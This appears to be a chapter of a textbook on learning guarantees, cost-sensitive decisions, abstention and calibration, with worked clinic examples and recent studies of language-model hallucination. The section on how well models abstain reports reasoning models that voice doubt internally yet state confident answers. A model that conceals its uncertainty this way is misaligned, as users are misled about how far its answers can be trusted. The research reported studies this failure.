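For a finite set of rules, two standard inequalities show how many examples this takes. Hoeffding's inequality concerns a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data. If the examples are i.i.d. and the losses lie between 0 and 1, then

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With M rules, therefore,

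P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε for at least one rule) ≤ 2M e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of failure we are willing to accept, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

For a million rules, a tolerance of 0.02 and 95% confidence, the number of examples needed is ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 17.5 / 0.0008, or about 21,900. We can then be 95% confident that every rule's true error rate is within 0.02 of its error rate on the examples. If so, the rule with the lowest error rate on the examples has a true error rate at most 0.04 above that of the best rule in the set, because its measured rate may be up to 0.02 too low and the best rule's may be up to 0.02 too high.

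The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so one rule needs about 4,600 examples and a billion rules need about 30,500. The tolerance matters much more. For a million rules, halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 quadruples the number of examples needed, from about 21,900 to about 87,500.

The range of the losses matters just as much. The clinic's losses run from 0 to 9, so 21,900 records guarantee its risk only to within 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 per person. That is a wide margin when the good rule has a risk of 0.3 and treating nobody has a risk of 0.9. To narrow the margin to 0.02, the clinic would need 81 times as many records, or nearly 1.8 million.

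Learning takes far fewer examples when a perfect rule exists. A rule with an error rate above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−nε). Haussler's requirement for this case is (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples, or about 840 with the same million rules.

### Infinite sets of rules and regularisation

A rule that compares a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold has infinitely many possible weights, so counting the rules gives no bound. But most small changes to the weights leave every patient in a sample on the same side of the threshold. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted the ways a set of rules can divide a sample. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points, d, that the rules can label as positive or negative in all 2^d ways. With two measurements, a straight line can divide three suitably placed patients in all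 8 ways but can't divide any four in all 16, so d is 3. With k measurements, d is k + 1.

In Vapnik's version of the resulting bound, with probability 1 − δ and for all rules at once, the true error rate is less than

R̂(h) + √{ [d(ln(2n/d) + 1) − ln δ] / n }.

For weighted sums of ten measurements, 21,900 records and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.07.

A larger set of rules usually contains one that fits the records better, but its second term is larger. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation balances the two. It arranges the rules in nested sets of increasing VC dimension, finds the best-fitting rule in each set, and picks the one for which the sum of the two terms is lowest. One way to build the nested sets is to limit the size of a neural network's weights w, which in practice means minimising

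R̂(w) + γ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and γ sets how heavily to penalise them. Neural network researchers already knew this as weight decay. It is an example of regularisation, the general name for accepting a worse fit to the training data in exchange for a simpler or more stable rule. When the loss is the negative log of a probability, weight decay is equivalent to starting from a prior belief that the weights are near zero. It therefore plays much the same part as the imaginary earlier cases with which builders of belief networks supplemented sparse records.

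Vapnik's evidence came from experiments on recognising handwritten and printed digits from US mail. A five-layer network trained on 9,709 digits by empirical risk minimisation alone misread 5.1% of 2,007 test digits. A training method with a form of weight decay reduced this to 4.1%, and a method that fitted a separate rule around each test digit reduced it to 3.3%. People misread about 2.5%. The first gain amounts to only about 20 digits, though Vapnik called both gains dramatic. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate measured on 2,007 examples is only guaranteed to be within 3 percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence. The inequality overstates the uncertainty when errors are rare, so the gains may well be real, but they are much too small to test the theory behind them.

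### Bounds for large neural networks

According to Haussler, the VC dimension of a neural network with a fixed design is at most slightly more than its number of weights. If the VC dimension d is one million, the second term of Vapnik's bound stays above 1 until there are about 2.7 million examples. No error rate can exceed 1, so until then the bound is useless, or what researchers call vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.02 would take about 30 billion examples. Yet networks with more weights than training examples often predict well.

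The bound is loose because it holds for every data distribution and every setting of the weights, including settings that training would never reach. Haussler conceded that such bounds are "overly pessimistic in practice" and that the basic theory predicts learning curves badly. He still thought that no amount of experiment could replace the security of a guarantee that holds for every distribution.

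The union bound above gives each rule an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. We can tighten the bound for some rules by giving each rule h its own share P(h), as long as we fix the shares before seeing the data and they add up to no more than 1. The term ln M then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so a rule with a larger share gets a tighter bound. A natural choice is to give a share of 2^(−C) to a rule that takes C bits to write down, which favours rules with short descriptions. Equal shares among a million rules correspond to descriptions of about 20 bits each. A network with a billion weights may still get a useful bound if it compresses well after training. PAC-Bayes theory extends this argument from single rules to probability distributions over rules.

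*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for deep networks, on a two-class version of a standard set of handwritten digits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression to obtain the first such bounds for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues treated each token (a word or part of a word), rather than each document, as a data point, and obtained bounds for a model with 70 billion parameters.

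A non-vacuous bound can still be loose. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the bound for the small language model GPT-2 is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. The measured loss is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 165 tokens, while the bound guarantees only the equivalent of guessing among about 29,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

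The best recent bounds are much closer to measured performance, mainly because they penalise only what a model learns after general pretraining. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied language models trained further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Their penalty has the same form as the one above, with the compressed size of the update in place of the count of rules. With 10,000 training problems, a penalty of 0.1 allows an update of only about 270 bits, or about seventeen 16-bit numbers. They therefore trained a large update first, then taught a student model with very few adjustable numbers (as few as one) to imitate the result. The bound still holds because it depends on the final model, not on how they found it. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the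 original model and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The guarantee covers the student, which kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. It also requires that the original model had not seen the training problems, because the shares must be fixed in advance.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) leaves the pretrained network unchanged and classifies each image by a vote among the labelled images that the network represents most similarly. At 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 1.4% on a standard ten-class problem, 12.1% on a hundred-class one and 23.1% on ImageNet. Networks with 304 million and 1.1 billion parameters got almost the same ImageNet bound, so size alone no longer makes the bound worse.

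A developer who only wants to know a model's error rate can measure it more easily by testing the model on records kept out of training. Because the model is fixed before it is tested on them, about 4,600 held-out records are enough to estimate the error rate to within 0.02, however many weights the model has. If the developer uses those records to choose among 1,000 models, about 13,200 are needed. Bounds from training data remain useful when there are too few labelled records to set some aside, and for explaining why large networks generalise.

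### Why classifier outputs estimate probabilities

The learning described so far produces a rule for acting, but the Bayes decision rule needs probabilities. Classifiers came to output probabilities partly because directly minimising the number of training errors is NP-hard, even for classifiers based on a weighted sum of the inputs. Developers therefore train on smoother losses, which are calculated from a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

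The most common loss function for predicted probabilities is log loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If a model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of disease, the loss is 1.20 if the patient is ill and 0.36 if not. The likelihood of a set of independent outcomes is the product of the probabilities the model gave them. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total log loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Minimising it therefore selects the model that makes the recorded outcomes most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation.

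Suppose the patient's true probability of disease is p and the model states q. The expected log loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Its derivative with respect to q is zero only at q = p, where the loss is lowest. For p = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.61 if the model predicts 0.3, 0.69 if it predicts 0.5 and 0.76 if it predicts 0.1. A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. Squared loss, (y − q)² with y equal to 1 for disease and 0 for health, is also proper, because its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Absolute loss, |y − q|, isn't proper. For p = 0.3 its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4q, so a model trained on it does best by predicting 0, and the clinic would never treat this patient.

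In 1990 John Bridle applied this reasoning to neural networks. He proposed a final step called softmax, which converts a network's raw scores z₁, …, z_k into positive numbers that add up to 1:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).

When such a network is trained by maximum likelihood, users can read its outputs as class probabilities. In 1991 Michael Richard and Richard Lippmann showed that the same holds for networks trained on squared loss or log loss, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A network could therefore replace the expert or the table of counts as the source of P(s | x), and the clinic could then apply its losses of 9 and 1 to those probabilities.

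This result is about expected loss under the true distribution, but a training set is only a sample from that distribution. If no two patients in the records have identical measurements, a model minimises training loss by giving a probability of 1 to each patient who turned out to be ill and 0 to each who did not. A sufficiently flexible network can get close to this by memorising the records. Dietterich cites maximum likelihood as a well-known cause of such overfitting, and regularisation is one remedy. A model can also be too rigid. If both very low and very high blood values indicate disease, a model whose output can only rise with the blood value will give wrong probabilities however much data it gets. The accuracy of a real classifier's probabilities therefore has to be measured.

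Log loss also complicates the bounds because it has no upper limit. A model that gives a probability of 0 to something that happens has an infinite loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) smooths the predictions to limit the loss. Its bound on the gap between training and test loss then shrinks as language models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion. In larger models, the loss varies less from token to token, and each parameter appears to store less information.

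### What the guarantee leaves out

A bound on risk applies to an average over patients. A rule with a true error rate of 7% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 7% of the population, so a doctor can't conclude that the patient in front of her has a 7% chance of being misclassified. The 95% confidence refers to the draw of the training records, not to her patient, and a clinic can't tell from those records alone whether its draw was among the 5% for which the bound may fail.

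The loss in the guarantee may also differ from the loss that matters when somebody acts. Suppose one model gives the clinic's 300 high-scoring patients a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.3, but is right about the other 700. A second model is right about the 300 but gives the others 0.11 instead of 1/70. The second model has the lower average log loss, 0.286 against 0.291. But 0.11 is just above the probability of 0.1 at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so the clinic would treat everybody, with a risk of 0.9 per person. The first model's error changes no decisions, and its risk is 0.3. Perfect probabilities would give the best decisions under any losses, but when two models are imperfect, the one with the lower training loss doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Dietterich objects more generally that optimisation assumes the objective is correct.

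Haussler's model also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the action. This is reasonable when the outcome is whether a patient already has the disease, but not when it is whether she is alive in five years, which may depend on the treatment. And the examples must be independent. If 21,900 records come from 5,000 patients who each attended several times, they contain less information than the formula assumes.

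Finally, the data can follow any distribution, but it must be the same in training and in use. A guarantee from the clinic's original region does not by itself carry over to the region with 2% prevalence, however many records it is based on, but labelled records from the new region can provide a new one. As Zhu and colleagues note, a model chosen without using the new records needs no penalty for its complexity, so about 4,600 of them would again be enough to estimate its error rate to within 0.02.

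## Turning probabilities into actions with costs, thresholds and abstention

A trained classifier gives the clinic a probability for each patient, but the clinic still has to decide whom to treat. With two actions and two states, the Bayes decision rule compares the probability with a single threshold, which depends only on the losses. A third action, such as referring the patient to a specialist, adds a second threshold. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that can answer a question or reply "I don't know".

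### The cost threshold

Let C_FP be the loss from treating a healthy person (a false positive) and C_FN the loss from missing a case (a false negative). For a patient with probability p of disease, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FP, and no treatment has an expected loss of p × C_FN. Treatment is therefore better when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With losses of 1 and 9, this threshold is 0.1, the probability at which the clinic's two actions have equal expected loss. Elkan (2001) gave the formula for any two-by-two table of losses in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, including tables in which correct decisions also have a loss. In that case, C_FP is the extra loss from treating a healthy person instead of leaving them alone, and C_FN is the extra loss from leaving an ill person untreated instead of treating them. Many classifiers choose the more probable class, which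 amounts to a threshold of 0.5 and is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

Losses can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a credit card transaction of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs x dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x), which is about 0.40 for a $10 purchase, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000. Of these three purchases, a 10% chance of fraud justifies refusing only the $1,000 one. The bank knows the amount when it decides, but in other problems the loss is unknown too. For those, Elkan and Bianca Zadrozny proposed learning one estimator for the probabilities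 and another for the costs.

Uncertainty about a loss doesn't always change the decision. Suppose the clinic's doctors think the loss from a missed case is equally likely to be 5 or 13, whoever the patient is. Expected loss depends only on the average, which is 9, so the threshold stays at 0.1. Averaging the two thresholds, 1/6 and 1/14, would wrongly give 0.12.

Sometimes nobody knows the losses until the model is in use. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compared two models across all possible cost ratios. Model A was better at ranking cases, while model B's probabilities had a lower squared loss.

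| How the threshold is set | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, treating scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| From the costs, using scores only to rank cases | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Both models did worst with the fixed threshold. Model A had the lowest loss of all, but only when the threshold didn't depend on its scores being accurate probabilities. A developer therefore needs to know how the user will turn scores into decisions before choosing between two models.

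### Changing the threshold or the training data

Developers can also build the losses into the training data. They multiply the number of healthy records by C_FP / C_FN, here 1/9, so that a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as a threshold of 0.1 had before. Out of 1,000 records, the clinic would keep all 100 from ill patients and 100 of the 900 from healthy ones. This multiplies everyone's odds of disease by nine, so a model trained on these records would output 0.79 instead of 0.3 for the higher-risk group and 0.12 instead of 1/70 for the rest. A threshold of 0.5 then selects the same 300 people for treatment as before.

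Elkan proved the general formula for this rebalancing, but he argued that it has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the losses afterwards. Rebalancing would also require the clinic to discard 800 healthy records, and if it duplicated ill patients instead, the model might overfit to them. Petrides and Verbeke (2020), in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*, add that developers have to retrain the model whenever the losses change. A doctor might also mistake the 0.79 for the patient's real probability of illness.

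*Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) found that, in one domain, resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs gave classifiers on the same ROC curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases a classifier flags against the share of negative cases it flags by mistake, so the three methods offered the same trade-offs. Reweighting can do better when a model is too simple to fit the true probabilities everywhere, because the best simple model then depends on how much each error matters.

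### Referral and the value of information

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. His rule adds abstention to the list of actions, with its own loss, and then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the clinic can refer a patient, at a loss of 0.45, to a specialist who always makes the right decision. Treatment has a lower expected loss than referral if 1 − p < 0.45, which means p > 0.55. Withholding treatment has a lower expected loss than referral if 9p < 0.45, which means p < 0.05. The clinic should refer patients whose probabilities are between 0.05 and 0.55.

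The 300 patients at 0.3 fall within this range, and referring them gives a loss of 300 × 0.45 = 135. The other 700 remain untreated, and the 10 missed cases among them add a loss of 90. The risk per person falls from 0.3 to 0.225. The referral range is lopsided because the losses are unequal. A patient with a probability of 0.06 is 94% likely to be healthy but still needs a referral, whereas one with a probability of 0.6 should go straight to treatment.

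Referral, like the heart patient's angiogram, is a way to get information before acting. The value of perfect information is the expected loss of the best action now minus the expected loss if the decision-maker first learned the true state. In the clinic, knowing the state reduces the loss to zero, so the value is the smaller of 1 − p and 9p. It peaks at 0.9 when p is at the treatment threshold of 0.1, and falls to 0.7 at p = 0.3 and about 0.13 at p = 1/70. Chow's rule refers exactly those patients for whom this value exceeds the loss from referral, so the clinic should never refer anybody if that loss is above 0.9.

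A real test is worth less than this, and information that could not change the decision is worth nothing, however accurate it is. Suppose a second blood test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. For a patient with a 0.1 probability of illness, a positive result raises the probability to 0.5 and a negative result lowers it to about 0.01, so the clinic would treat only after a positive result. The expected loss falls from 0.9 to 0.18, so the test is worth 0.72. For a patient at 0.3, it is worth only 0.36, less than the specialist's price of 0.45.

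### Selective classification

Often nobody can quantify the harm of abstaining, but a developer can say what error rate is acceptable. Selective classification weighs a model's error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it answers. (The literature calls this share "coverage", a word that has a different meaning for sets of predicted outcomes.) If the clinic's model always named the more likely state, it would call everybody healthy and be wrong about 10% of them. If it abstained on the 300 higher-risk patients, it would answer 70% of cases with an error rate of 10/700, or 1.4%. As before, the error rate does not reflect that all ten errors are sick patients whom the model called healthy.

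To meet a target error rate, developers need a score that predicts which answers are wrong and a threshold beyond which the model abstains. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this on small language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They trained a score to predict errors from signals such as how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. They then used separate labelled calibration data to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate among answered cases to at most 10%, with 90% confidence. That guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration data, so they tested the method under various kinds of data shift.

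Their method exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. Using the model's highest probability as the score, with the threshold set the same way, exceeded it in 5 to 15. If the guarantee had held in every test, we would expect at most about 2.7 failures. Their score therefore helped considerably but did not restore the guarantee. One of the shifts they tested removed the correct option from the list, so any answer was wrong.

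### Deferring to a fallible person

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed loss, but the loss from passing a case to a person depends on how often that person is wrong about cases of that kind. Methods for learning to defer use records that contain both the true outcome and the person's own decision. They train the classifier together with the rule for passing cases on, so the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. A case should go to the person when

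expected loss of the person's decision + cost of their time < expected loss of the model's best action.

Suppose missing an ill patient has a loss of 9, treating a healthy one has a loss of 1, and consulting a doctor adds 0.1 per patient. Among patients with a 0.3 probability of illness, the doctor misses 20% of those who are ill and treats 10% of those who are healthy. Deferring to her has an expected loss of (0.3 × 0.2 × 9) + (0.7 × 0.1 × 1) + 0.1 = 0.71, slightly more than the 0.7 from treating every patient. The clinic should therefore not consult her about these patients, even though she would be wrong about only 13% of them and treating everyone is wrong for 70%. If she missed only 10% of the ill patients, deferring would have an expected loss of 0.44 and would be clearly better.

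Her average accuracy over all patients would be a poor guide, because the patients who confuse the model may also confuse her. Saeed and colleagues cite a similar finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that smaller models that choose among options tend to err on the same items as the larger language models meant to check them. This limits what a developer gains by passing hard cases to the larger model.

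### Scoring language models for abstaining

Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its answer has probability c of being correct, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c > t. A penalty of 1 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 to 0.75 and a penalty of 9 to 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right beats admitting ignorance.

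Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep stating plausible falsehoods because most are graded without a penalty for wrong answers. They first show that a model can be expected to state some falsehoods after its initial training on text, even if the text contains no errors. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

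Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But developers choose their training methods partly by benchmark scores, and of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They proposed that existing benchmarks penalise errors and state the threshold in each question's instructions, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh another specialised test for hallucination.

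Kalai's follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to illustrate the problem.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but with a penalty of 1 per error, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions, while GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from abstaining. Forcing GPT-5-mini to answer increased its correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its errors by 56.

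The same study tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check reduced every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. When the instructions stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini. A developer who wanted a high score would therefore adopt the check only under the stated penalty.

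This argument is open to several objections. The *Nature* paper itself concedes that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and that grading answers only as correct, wrong or abstaining has no category for a hedged guess. A single penalty also can't represent the different harms of, say, a wrong acronym and a wrong weight limit for a lift. And GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of questions although the popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so developers can evidently reduce guessing before the benchmarks change. This counts against the 2025 paper's claim that only changing how those benchmarks are scored can solve the problem.

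Grading also affects training directly when developers use right-or-wrong scores as rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that such rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate because they do not penalise guessing. They had models state a confidence with each answer and added a squared-loss term for that confidence to the reward. This made both the answers and the stated confidence more accurate. A user can also compare the stated confidence with a threshold.

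### How well language models abstain

Penalties only help if models can tell when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on over 35,000 questions with no definite answer, for example because they lacked essential information, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed how often they abstained when they should. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

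Some of the reasoning models expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer when they should have abstained. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain.

On answerable questions, the four frontier models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

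Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" increased the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Reporting only the 91% would have made the models look cautious, when they were mostly reacting to the wording.

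The models mostly ignored the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their own accuracy, so poor knowledge of that accuracy was not the only cause. Moon also gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Moon's results come from small models and a single author, and other work that Moon cites found that large models do abstain more as the threshold rises. But large models still don't follow it closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident.

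People using a model they can't retrain can also state rewards in the prompt, as *I-CALM* (2026) does. Moon reports that models in that study responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. A more direct solution is to take the decision away from the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using labelled questions, and had a separate program apply the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold never increases the number of answers. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line.

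### Wrong losses, wrong probabilities and missing actions

People easily write down inconsistent losses. Elkan criticised a widely used loan data set whose cost table gives a loss of 5 for lending to somebody who defaults, 1 for refusing somebody who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. He argued that both kinds of refusal should have the same entry, because refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's money whoever the applicant is. A consistent table gives 0 for any refusal, a loss of 5 for a default and a gain of 1 for a repaid loan. In this case, both tables lead the bank to refuse when the probability of default exceeds 1/6, although they give different totals. Mixing the tables is worse, because if the bank counts the profit on a repaid loan both as a gain from lending and as a cost of refusing, the threshold rises to 2/7 and the bank approves some loans on which it expects to lose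 money.

Adding referral creates a second threshold, so there are more ways for a wrong probability to change the action. If the clinic's model gave the 700 low-risk patients a probability of 0.06 instead of 1/70, the clinic would refer them as well as the other 300. Its risk would be 0.45 per person, twice the risk with accurate probabilities. Elkan observed that naive Bayes classifiers often rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommended choosing their threshold by experiment.

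An accurate probability of disease doesn't measure how much the treatment helps. If treatment prevented only half the harm, treating an ill person would still leave a loss of 4.5, and the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 0.18. If the benefit varies between patients, the clinic has to estimate it for each of them. Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues (2021), in *To Do or Not to Do*, derive a decision rule that combines the probability of the outcome, the estimated effect of acting, and the costs and benefits. Estimating the effect is harder than estimating the probability, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other action. The standard solution is a randomised trial. In marketing, such estimates can identify customers who would have stayed without an offer and customers whom a retention offer would drive away.

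The rule also can't select an action that nobody has listed. Before the clinic added referral, its best action for a patient at 0.3 had an expected loss of 0.7, and the calculation gave no sign that an option with a loss of 0.45 was missing. In an example for language models from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. Guessing a dose is dangerous and "I don't know" is little use to the owner, but a scoring scheme that allows only those two replies gives no credit for asking what the dog weighs.

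## Calibration of stated probabilities

When the clinic treats patients with a stated probability of 0.3, it assumes that about 30% of them are ill. A model is calibrated if this agreement holds for every probability q that it gives:

P(disease | model gives q) = q.

If the model is calibrated, the clinic's average losses will match the expected losses it calculates. Treating patients with a stated probability of 0.3 will have an average loss of 0.7, and no rule based only on the model's output can have a lower average loss than the Bayes decision rule. This holds for any losses, so a developer can supply a calibrated model without knowing how bad its users consider a missed case.

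A model can be calibrated without distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. A model that gives everybody a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the clinic's patients are ill. But it is useless, since acting on it has a risk of 0.9 per person, the same as having no model. The model that gives a probability of 0.3 to 300 people and 1/70 to the other 700 is also calibrated, and acting on it reduces the risk to 0.3 per person.

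### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. The developer sorts held-out cases into bins by stated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots each bin's average stated probability against the fraction of its cases that turned out positive. For a calibrated model, the points lie near the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few cases.

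Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average stated probability in b − fraction positive in b|.

When there are many classes, researchers usually look only at the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. They compare that probability, called the model's confidence, with how often the model is right.

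The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 0.12 to a group of whom 5% are ill and 0.18 to an equally large group of whom 25% are ill. If both groups fall in the same bin, the average stated probability and the fraction ill are both 0.15, so the ECE is zero. Very small bins cause the opposite problem. With 20 patients per bin and a true frequency of 0.1, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.05 for a perfectly calibrated model. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warn that ECE estimates can be strongly biased, and they check their own results with several versions of the measure.

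The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a model's average squared loss. It measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. If the model gives probability q_k to n_k of the n patients, a fraction o_k of them are ill, and the overall prevalence is o, then

Brier score = Σ (n_k / n)(q_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is the miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the prevalence. The last term is the score for predicting the prevalence for everybody, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The clinic's accurate model has a resolution of 0.017 and no miscalibration, so its score is 0.09 − 0.017 = 0.073.

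The table adds the two flawed models from the discussion of log loss.

| Probability for the 300 | Probability for the 700 | ECE | Brier score | Risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/70 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1/70 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.9 |

As with log loss, a worse ECE or Brier score doesn't always mean worse decisions. The model that gives 0.6 has the worst score on both but the same risk as the accurate model.

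### What miscalibration costs

Suppose the model gives a group of patients a probability of 0.2, but only 5% of them are ill. The clinic treats them, with an expected loss of 0.95 per patient. Not treating them would have an expected loss of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, so the wrong probability raises the expected loss by 0.5 per patient.

Miscalibration changes the clinic's action only if the stated probability and the true frequency f are on opposite sides of the 0.1 threshold. The extra loss per patient is then the difference between the two actions' expected losses, |(1 − f) − 9f| = |1 − 10f|. If the model understates the risk, giving 0.05 to a group of whom 20% are ill, the clinic leaves them untreated and the extra loss is 1 per patient. This is twice the extra loss from the reverse error, in which the model gives 0.2 to a group of whom 5% are ill.

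A wrong probability can also mislead the clinic when the action is right. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to patients whose true frequency is 0.3, the clinic correctly treats them but expects a loss of 0.4 per patient when the true expected loss is 0.7. It might then turn down a referral that would be worth the price.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Developers can often correct a model's probabilities without retraining it, by fitting a function that adjusts its outputs. They need to fit this function to labelled cases from outside the training data. A model that has memorised its training records may rank every ill patient in them above every healthy one, and a function fitted to those records would then turn every score into 0 or 1.

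John Platt proposed one such correction in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. Platt scaling passes the score f through an S-shaped curve,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(Af + B)),

and picks the A and B that minimise log loss on the calibration cases. Take the model that gives 0.6 and 1/70, and let f be the logarithm of its odds. With A = −0.73 and B = 1.14, the curve converts 0.6 into 0.3 and leaves 1/70 where it was. To avoid overfitting, Platt replaced the targets of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. With 100 ill and 900 healthy calibration cases, they are 101/102 and 1/902. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) explains that these values follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels.

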